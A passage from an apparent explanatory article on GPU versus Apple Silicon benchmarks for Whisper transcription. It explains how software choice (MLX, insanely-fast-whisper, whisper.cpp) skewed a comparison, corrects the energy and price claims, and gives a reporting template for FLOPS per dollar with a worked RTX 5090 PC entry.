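| M1 Pro, 16 GPU cores | insanely-fast-whisper | 263 s |

In the first four rows, two Macs appear to be almost twice as fast as the RTX 4090. But the Macs ran MLX software, which Apple wrote for its own chips, while the RTX 4090 ran general-purpose code. Someone on Hacker News then tried insanely-fast-whisper, which transcribes several stretches of a recording at once and uses a faster method for attention. Wehrens installed it on the RTX 4090 and got the transcript in 8 seconds, 23 times as fast as before. The M1 Pro was slower with this program than with MLX.

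In each machine's best result, the RTX 4090 was 27 times as fast as the M1 Pro and 12 times as fast as the M3 Max. Its 8-second time excludes loading the model. The Hacker News user measured about 15 seconds with loading, which would still make the card over six times as fast as the M3 Max. The 8-second test also used a newer version of the model, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is too large for this to change which machine is faster.

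A simple comparison of peak throughput would have cast doubt on the original result. The M3 Max has 40 GPU cores, which gives about 14 TFLOPS at the base M3's clock speed, and the RTX 4090 has a BF16 peak of about 165 TFLOPS. The ratio is about 12, the same as in the corrected test. Such a close match is partly luck, but a test in which the Mac wins needs an explanation, and the software is the first thing to check.

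AppleInsider added the new times to its article and wrote that the result for power consumption had not changed. That is true of watts but not of energy per transcript. The PC drew 242 W above idle, and the M1 Pro MacBook drew 38 W above idle. With the original software, a transcript used about 45,000 joules on the PC and 8,200 on the Mac. If the card drew the same power for 8 seconds, it would use about 1,900 joules. Even at its rated 450 W, it would use 3,600 joules, less than half the Mac's figure.

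The article also compared the card's $1,599 starting price with that of a MacBook Pro with a basic M3. The card's price didn't include the rest of a PC, and nobody had tested that laptop. The article should have compared the price of the M3 Max machine with that of a whole PC. To match the PC's transcripts per dollar, the Mac would have had to cost about a twelfth as much as the PC.

Software matters just as much on a Mac. In *updated my mlx_whisper vs. whisper.cpp benchmark* (2026), a Mac user found that an MLX version of Whisper ran a newer Whisper model twice as fast as the popular program whisper.cpp. Testing only whisper.cpp would have halved the Mac's apparent performance per dollar.

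### What to publish with a figure

Anyone publishing a single FLOPS-per-dollar figure should state the exact hardware, the number format, the source of the speed figure, the price with its date and seller, and what the price covers. Anyone publishing a trend should also state the rule for including chips, the inflation index and the weighting. This is an entry for the complete PC with an RTX 5090.

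| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090, 32 GB, in a single-card desktop PC |
| Format | Dense BF16 on the Tensor Cores, with FP32 running totals |
| Speed | 209.5 TFLOPS, Nvidia's peak at the boost clock |
| Price | $8,200 in the United States, before sales tax |
| What the price covers | Card at $6,599 (cheapest at Newegg, 15 November 2026) and an estimated $1,600 for the rest of the PC |
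| Result | 26 billion FLOPS per dollar |
| Expected when training | 15 to 19 billion, at 59% to 73% of peak |
| Left out | Electricity, resale value and memory limits |

The one-line version of the entry is "26 billion FLOPS per dollar (dense BF16 peak, complete RTX 5090 PC at $8,200 before tax, November 2026)".
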